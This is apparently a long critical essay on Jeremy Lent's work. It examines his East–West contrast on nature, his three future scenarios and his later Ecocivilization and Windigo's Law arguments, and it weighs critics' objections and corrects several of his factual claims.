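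According to Mirsky, Elvin's own explanation is "the pursuit of power and profit". In early China, states that exploited their surroundings tended to defeat states that did not. If so, competition would have favoured exploitation whatever metaphors people held. McNeill finds this plausible for the centuries when Chinese states fought each other, but less so for periods when one government ruled China. Elvin also judged that eighteenth-century China was probably more degraded than northwestern Europe, according to Trinity College Library's *The Retreat of the Elephants*. Other historians, notably Kenneth Pomeranz, think environmental pressure was greater in Europe. At least for the time before factories, this dispute makes it hard to accept Cavé's statement that environmental damage in China never approached the systematic extent that became normal in Europe.

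### What philosophers can tell us about everyone else

Lent relies mostly on philosophers' writings to establish what the Chinese thought. Ellis objects that ordinary people and political leaders may not have agreed with them, and that thinkers may praise harmony because there is so little of it. He cites the Catholic Church's ban on artificial contraception, which is a poor guide to what Catholics do. According to Tuan, Chinese officials wrote eloquently about conservation because they kept facing environmental crises. One sixteenth-century scholar warned that farmers on the bare slopes of Shanxi had left nothing to hold back a flood.

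Tuan had a good way of teaching this to American students who looked to the East for wisdom. He asked them to imagine a Chinese mandarin who had read Thoreau and John Muir and then toured the quaint towns of New England and the great national parks. The mandarin would go home admiring the Americans and ashamed of his own country's carelessness.

The objection applies equally to Lent's Western evidence. If Zhu Xi is a poor guide to how Song loggers behaved, Bacon is a poor guide to how English ones did, and the documents Lent relies on cannot establish premise 4 for either civilisation. Evidence that a belief affected a particular decision would be more useful, and some exists. Weller (2011), in *Chinese Cosmology and Environment*, describes a neighbourhood about to vote on a new factory. People said that the night before the vote, the goddess Guanyin possessed a woman in the crowd and announced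 that the factory would doom the neighbourhood. The factory's opponents won the referendum, and everyone credited the events of that night. The temple trees that Tuan mentions are another example. In both cases belief changed what people did to a particular place, as the weak reading predicts, but on a far smaller scale than that of a civilisation.

Tuan also gives Lent some support on temperament. Adams, in *Yi-Fu Tuan (1930–)*, describes Tuan as suspicious in his early work of the ideal of harmony between people and their environment, so Tuan had no wish to flatter China. Yet he thought that the Chinese felt at home on earth and lacked a combative spirit, while Christianity had given Westerners a sense of worth that goes beyond nature. "Vis-a-vis nature, we Chinese do not rage," he said. He offered this as a personal impression, and it doesn't change his figures on the forests.

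### Geography and the Industrial Revolution

Montague thinks that Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, had already explained the rise of the West better in *Why the West Rules – For Now* (2010). Morris holds that large groups of people behave in much the same way everywhere, and that geography accounts for the differences between regions. He explains in *Ian Morris's Big Idea* that geography affects how societies develop, for instance through the plants and animals available to domesticate, and that development in turn changes how geography affects them. Western Europe's position on the Atlantic was of little use until people had ships that could cross it. Prospect's *Is the west still the best*, which gives Morris's case, says that Chinese sailors were just as daring as European ones but had twice as far to go to reach the Americas.

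This explains very well who reached the Americas, but less well why Europeans were still exploring when the Chinese had stopped. Collins, in *Morris's Why the West Rules For Now*, suspects that if the two had swapped places on the map, China would probably still not have found the Americas, unless Zheng He had done so. Some difference in politics or values must explain the rest. The weak reading of Lent's thesis could provide part of that explanation, but competition among Europe's many courts could also provide it, without appealing to Plato's ideas.

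Montague also complains that Lent does not explain why the Industrial Revolution happened among people who thought like Descartes and not among Neo-Confucians. Lent answers, in Cavé's summary, that the Chinese may never have wanted a scientific revolution of the European kind, and that asking why they didn't have one is a European habit. That is reasonable for theoretical science, but people in Song China wanted iron, salt and coins in enormous quantities, and turned to coal when they ran short of charcoal. Metaphors common to the whole of Europe also can't explain why industry took off in Britain before France or Spain. Lent would do better to cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who gives Bacon's programme a real part in the Industrial Revolution because it encouraged people to put natural knowledge to practical use. Mokyr's account also depends on Europe's political divisions and on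 skilled craftsmen, so it supports only the weak reading.

Montague also objects that Lent praises the Neo-Confucians for uniting li (pattern) and qi (matter and energy), but treats the pattern of people's thoughts as decisive in his own history and gives geography and economics, the equivalent of qi, a lesser role. Lent's feedback loop answers this objection in principle, but he spends far more of the book on ideas than on coal, crops or distances.

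### Praise, doubts and Lent's reply

The book's warmest admirer is the environmental journalist George Monbiot. In a column that Resilience republished as *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2018), he called it the most profound and far-reaching book he had ever read. He had long suspected that something deeper than corporate power and the pursuit of growth kept people from acting on what they knew about the environment, and he thought Lent seemed to have found it. Monbiot retells the story from Plato through Augustine to Descartes but does not discuss China, so his praise is not evidence that the comparison with China works. The writer John Higgs called the book "important, necessary, and wise" on BBC Radio 4, as quoted by Terry Findlay.

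Blanks is more divided. He thinks the book is worth reading because it challenges his own field, big history, which combines the history of the universe and humanity into one scientific narrative. If Reason, Progress and Truth are products of a particular culture, as Lent argues, then big historians may be spreading the outlook that caused the damage they worry about. But he says the contrasts between East and West "will not stand up to close scrutiny". Lent writes that Europeans used the new science to justify world domination while the Chinese sought harmonisation, and Blanks replies that this leaves out too much. It omits, for example, China's invasion of Vietnam and its dispossession of the Miao.

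Lent has anticipated some of this. He told Fabian that people should not idealise East Asia, which was "also very patriarchal and hierarchical, and based a lot on empire", and that he does not want a return to a Chinese golden age. This is a good answer to the charge of romanticism, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend. If people who saw nature as a web of life also built empires and cleared most of their forests, then the metaphor did not restrain them much, and its absence in Europe does little to explain European conquest. Lent could still hold that Chinese ideas are worth borrowing because people today might act on them more consistently than the Ming emperors did, but he would have to explain what would make them do so.

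## Three futures: collapse, a divided humanity or a change of values

In the book's last chapter, "Trajectories to Our Future", Lent considers what might make people act differently. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary, his answer is that neither new technology nor better policy will be enough unless people first confront the deep assumptions that push them towards destruction. This is premise 5, a demanding one because it makes new root metaphors necessary for a sustainable future, not merely helpful.

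### Crash, escape or orbit

In *The Future Is What We Make of It*, Lent (2017) compares civilisation to a satellite with faulty controls. The satellite may crash, escape the earth's gravity or, with great care, settle into a stable orbit. The book's three scenarios follow the same pattern, except that in the second only some people escape.

Collapse requires only that people carry on as they are. Lent told Fabian in 2019 that the climate was heading towards a state in which civilisation could not continue. Even if someone magically fixed the climate, he said, deforestation, the loss of species and the destruction of marine life would have the same result. He added that by mid-century the sea would hold more plastic than fish. That popular forecast is much less certain than the climate science, because estimates of the amount of fish in the ocean differ about tenfold. Lent does not think collapse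 is certain. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog reports that he disagreed with Jem Bendell, whose widely downloaded paper "Deep Adaptation" argued that breakdown was inevitable and had already begun.

In the techno-split, present inequalities deepen over a few decades while new technologies arrive. Lent mentioned genetic enhancement to Fabian, along with unequal access to clean water, food, the internet and AI. Most people would suffer the full effects of collapse, while a minority, "maybe as many as a billion people", would withdraw into fortress communities and feel much less of it. He meant everyone who is affluent now, including many of his own readers, not just the richest one per cent. He said this split would be the greatest moral crime humanity had ever committed. He suspected that the prospect of being protected helps explain why powerful people do so little to prevent collapse.

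The Great Transformation is the future Lent wants. In the part of the book excerpted by Kosmos, he proposes replacing the metaphors of machine and conquest with the systems view of life, in which people understand living things through their relations within larger wholes. He derives three core values from this view: caring more about quality of life than about possessions, extending fairness and dignity beyond one's own group, and making the flourishing of nature a basis for major decisions. He imagines that by late in the century, a reorganised United Nations would have powers to protect the oceans and the atmosphere, and perhaps there would be an enforceable declaration of the rights of nature. He expects income gaps between rich and poor nations to still be massive then, but shrinking.

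| | Collapse | Techno-split | Great Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Growth goes on destroying the systems people depend on | Inequality deepens as powerful technologies arrive | Enough people change their values, and the economy changes with them |
| Winners | Nobody for long | An affluent minority | Most people, and the rest of nature |
| Losers | Almost everyone | The majority | Those who profit from exploitation |
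| Values | Endless growth and the conquest of nature | The same, with the rich looking after their own | Quality of life, shared humanity and sustainability |

Lent says little about who would lose from the Great Transformation, but people who profit from exploitation would, and they would presumably resist it.

Fabian suggested a fourth scenario that combines the other three: severe disruption, a split between people who can afford to survive it and people who can't, and new ways of living that develop in the meantime. Lent agreed and said all three had already begun. He saw collapse in Syria and the Central African Republic, a divide between rich and poor everywhere, and pockets of people living by ecological principles. By January 2024, his own forecast was close to this combined scenario. In *The Eco-Civilization Framework*, Lent (2024) wrote that nobody will know whether a flourishing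 future is possible until after this century's turmoil.

Fabian's suggestion that the scenarios could happen together is an improvement, because the techno-split already includes a collapse for most people. But it doesn't fit the image of the satellite, which cannot crash and stay in orbit at the same time. If the scenarios do happen together, humanity doesn't choose one of them, and the important question is how many people end up living in each.

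### Transhumanism and unequal access

Transhumanism is the project of using technology to extend human capacities beyond present biological limits. Max More, one of its leading proponents, calls it a life philosophy and a field that studies the promises and dangers of such technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this description underplays transhumanists' faith that enhancement will do more good than harm. Lent discusses the subject in sections such as "Transcending Our Humanity" and "Pure Intelligence?".

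According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists suggest that the mind is reducible to information, and argue that a machine could therefore become conscious. A mind made of information could in principle leave its body, as Plato's soul could, which connects transhumanism to Lent's history, although transhumanists reach this idea through reductionism. However, a person who wants gene therapy to slow ageing need not believe any of this, and wants to keep the body.

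Transhumanism also differs from the techno-split, which requires unequal access. An enhancement available to everyone would not divide humanity. A techno-split could also happen without any enhancement, if only the rich had walls, food and clean water.

In *Technosplit*, Lent (2017) asks whether people will soon program social inequality into DNA. As evidence of existing inequality, he writes that the wealthy OECD countries consume 86 per cent of the world's goods and services and the poorest fifth of humanity 1.3 per cent, but the United Nations had published the same shares in 1998, before much of China's growth. The gap was still enormous in 2017, though incomes in poor and rich countries had been moving closer together.

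Transhumanists reply that technologies start out expensive and then spread. The inventor Ray Kurzweil often points out that mobile phones barely worked when only the rich could afford them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that governments could subsidise enhancements for the children of poor families. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 now, but prices do not always fall. The first treatment to use CRISPR gene editing went on sale in the United States in 2023 at $2.2 million per patient.

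The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. So far, then, the evidence on access to AI favors the transhumanists.

But cheap AI does not supply clean water or spread ownership. Each time the price of AI falls, employers who replace staff with it gain, and the staff lose bargaining power. So as prices fall, the poor are less likely to go without AI but more likely to have it without bargaining power.

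### How quickly values can change

Lent told Fabian that people had "a decade or two at most" to make the necessary changes, so he needs evidence that values can change fast. His main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which people had regarded as essential to the world economy. Abolition shows that a moral movement can defeat a profitable business, but it happened slowly. British campaigners organised against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free most of the empire's slaves and pay their owners £20 million. The United States abolished slavery only after fighting a civil war, and Brazil did not abolish it until 1888.

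Abolition also raises a problem for premise 5. Many British campaigners were Quakers or evangelical Christians who argued that enslaved people had souls and were equal before God. They helped bring about a major change of values while keeping the beliefs about God, the soul and the Bible that Lent holds partly responsible for the domination of nature. Lent could answer that belief in an immortal soul helps people care about other humans but gives them no reason to care about a river. That is reasonable, but it means abolition is not a precedent for replacing a root metaphor.

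Rachel Carson's campaign is a better precedent. In 1962 she attacked the indiscriminate use of pesticides, and critics called her hysterical. She also attacked the metaphor directly, writing that the "control of nature" was a phrase "conceived in arrogance". By the end of 1972 the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency and had banned most uses of the pesticide DDT. By Lent's figures, 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and some 200 million people in 141 countries demonstrated in 1990. But people can demonstrate because they are worried without having adopted a new worldview, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

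Governments have also solved one global environmental problem without people having to give up the metaphor of nature as a machine. In Montreal in 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. This shows that new root metaphors aren't necessary for every part of a sustainable future. It doesn't refute premise 5, though, because substitutes for a few chemicals are much easier to find than substitutes for economic growth.

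Lent expects the internet to speed up the change. He cites the environmentalist Paul Hawken's count of more than a million organisations working for humanitarian causes, and he cites Metcalfe's law. He writes that under this law a network's usefulness "grows exponentially when its connections grow arithmetically". This is wrong, because the law makes a network's value proportional to the number of possible links between its users, which is n(n−1)/2 for n users and so grows roughly with the square of n. Ten users have 45 possible links and 20 users have 190, about four times as many. With exponential growth that doubled the number for each new user, it would rise about a thousandfold over the same range.

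Lent's inference from the law is a bigger problem than the mistake. The law counts possible links, but most of Hawken's million organisations will never contact each other. Corporations and propagandists also benefit from larger networks. Lent's other argument, about tipping points, is more plausible. People tend to hold their group's opinions even when circumstances have changed, so once enough of them change their minds, the rest may quickly follow, whether the new idea is good or bad.

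### A chapter without a method

Ellis thought the last chapter should have been stronger. He wanted to know how people can change Western metaphors if these have caused so much harm, but he found mostly "futuristic speculations", with the Great Transformation only at the very end. Judge (2019) complained in *Patterning Intuition with the Fifth Discipline* that the chapter mostly echoes other futurists' scenarios and makes little use of the rest of the book's insights. He asked whether Lent had made the future a "historical afterthought".

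The chapter's proportions support both of them. Judge lists its sixteen sections on his site, Laetus in Praesens. Seven are about technological futures, from engineering the planet to the Singularity, and only the last three are about the Great Transformation. Judge also notes that Lent never draws a diagram of a feedback loop between culture and the material world, though Lent says much of the book traces such loops. The omission matters because a reader who wants to intervene in a loop needs to know where it can be broken. Judge's own proposal, which arranges the sections around a pentagram, is no easier to act on.

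Ellis recommends meditation, the arts and critical thinking to get people used to comparing a metaphor with its alternatives when they make a judgement. He also wants them to look for more helpful readings of the metaphors they already have. This might well make people less dogmatic. But the abolitionists and Carson's followers also needed petitions, boycotts and laws, and Ellis says much less about those.

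### Ecocivilization and Windigo's Law

By October 2018, Lent had begun to write more about structures. In an article for Common Dreams (2018), he argued that plans for green growth offer false hope because they do not address the causes of collapse. In a blog post that month, Lent (2018) still put values first, writing that the framework of the global economy had to change but that this would happen only when enough people rejected the mainstream culture.

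*Ecocivilization: Making a World that Works for All* (Melville House, May 2026) is his attempt to describe the alternative in detail. An ecocivilization is a society designed on ecological principles, so that people and other living things can thrive together. Lent now works by backcasting, which means starting from a future worth having and asking what would have to happen to reach it. In an essay that accompanies the book, extracts from which appear in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Ecocivilization*, he proposes four "structural cornerstones":

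- a social dividend, his name for a universal basic income, as everyone's share of an inherited common wealth
- corporate charters that expire after five years, which a randomly selected panel of affected people would renew only if the company had served people and planet as well as profit
- citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate with expert help
- legal rights for nature, like those that Ecuador wrote into its constitution in 2008

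This answers much of the complaint about method, though it offers institutions rather than the personal practice Ellis wanted. Lent insists that the four depend on each other. For instance, he says that rights of nature are of little use without a government willing to enforce them. He is probably right, but this dependence makes the programme harder to start.

His diagnosis has changed too. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), the book begins with capitalism, which Lent describes as a system of exploitation, extraction and elite wealth accumulation. He compares it to the Windigo, an Ojibwe cannibal monster that grows hungrier the more it eats. Jonathon Porritt quotes the passage admiringly in *The politics of hope in a broken world* (Resilience, 2026). In *AI and Ecocivilization* (July 2026), Lent formulated Windigo's Law, the principle that capital "will never cease to exploit any new opportunity"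 for greater returns. He argues that even well-meant inventions end up serving extraction because investors fund only what promises a profit.

This fairly describes what investors do when nothing stops them, but it is false as a general law, because legislators stopped capital from exploiting the slave trade and ozone-destroying chemicals. Lent's own charter reform would be pointless if the law had no exceptions. He overstates the Jevons paradox in the same way. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. Lent says that efficiency gains "inevitably" lead to more exploitation and that fifty years of data confirm this. He seems to have in mind a 2017 study by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, which found that the use of nearly every material it examined had grown. But most of the exceptions were toxic substances, such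 as asbestos, that governments had restricted.

In 2017, Lent already wrote that the capitalist economic system was driving the crisis and that "massive corporate networks" dominated global civilisation. But he treated values as the more basic cause, calling endless growth and the conquest of nature the system's "underlying values". If Windigo's Law is right, a company founder who sees nature as a web of life will end up behaving much like one who sees it as a machine. This idea brings Lent closer to Elvin, who attributed the loss of China's forests to the pursuit of power and profit.

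Lent still gives culture an important role. In the essay on the four cornerstones, he borrows the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of cultural hegemony and argues that neoliberalism has taught people to mistake a political choice for human nature. He now uses metaphors more to explain why people tolerate a destructive system than why they wanted to destroy anything. This position is easier to defend, but the Soviet Union fits the 2017 book better than the 2026 essay, because its leaders had the metaphor of conquest but no private capital. Stalin announced a Great Plan for the Transformation of Nature in 1948, and later Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton.

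### AI and the techno-feudal world

In the July essay, Lent applies Windigo's Law to AI. He accepts that AI may help to cure most diseases, but expects its owners to use it to intensify exploitation. He warns of a "techno-feudal world" in which a few people own the AI that does the work, and everyone else loses the power to strike because nobody needs their labour. He says over a third of American workers are already in the gig economy, though that figure includes anyone who does some freelance work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2023 that about 7 per cent were independent contractors in their main job.

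In 2019 Lent feared that a billion affluent people would save themselves and abandon the rest, and he appealed to their consciences. In his 2026 scenario there are far fewer winners and most of that billion are among the losers, so he can appeal to their interests instead. This appeal is better politics, but the two scenarios need different remedies, because taxing a tiny elite would not necessarily persuade a comfortable billion to consume less.

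Lent has also changed his mind about the internet, which in 2017 he thought would help people see themselves as part of one web of life. He now blames the big platforms for destroying any shared sense of reality, and fears that AI will destroy what is left of it. He says that false news stories reach six times as many people as true ones. The best-known study, which Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues published in 2018, instead found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Lent also takes up the philosopher Zak Stein's idea of attachment hacking, in which companies build AI companions that exploit people's need for close relationships to keep them on their screens.

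Lent's *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (Resilience, 2023) proposed countering the risk with a better understanding of intelligence and human flourishing. His 2026 essay puts ownership first. He has promised a second essay on the unexpected opportunities AI may give people working for change, and a third on what it would mean to align AI with the flourishing of humans and other living things. Resilience reposted the 2026 essay in October of that year, and its list of his articles up to then includes neither of the others.

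### Replies to the newer work

Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, praises Lent's descriptions of the present but asks how anyone could reach the future he wants when a few malicious people could stop the advance at any stage. Lent's model is the Mont Pelerin Society, the group of free-market economists who first met in 1947 and spent decades building think tanks, university posts and political allies. The choice is shrewd and supports his view that ideas can change history. Milton Friedman, one of the society's founding members, wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas that are lying around. Lent likewise expects his opportunity to come when the present order starts to break down. But the society had wealthy backers who stood to gain from its success, and it still needed more than thirty years to achieve it.

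Michael Lewis raises a different problem in Resilience's *An exchange on Jeremy Lent's essay 'Toward an Ecocivilization'* (2026). He does not dispute the vision, but he argues that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists think the earth stays reasonably stable, and that every theory of social change took that stability for granted. He therefore thinks people should reconsider their priorities before they choose a strategy. This is a serious difficulty for backcasting, because a route worked out backwards from a good future may start from conditions that no longer exist. Citizens' assemblies, for example, need a functioning government. But crossing a boundary means that risks are rising, not that collapse has arrived, and governments did act on ozone, one of the two boundaries that people have not crossed.

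Lewis also offers a material explanation for the confidence that Lent traces to metaphors. Coal and then oil gave people so much energy that for two centuries human ingenuity seemed able to overcome any natural limit. Fossil fuels may well explain why so many people came to believe that humans could conquer nature, but they cannot explain where the idea came from, because Bacon called for that conquest in 1620, long before steam power.
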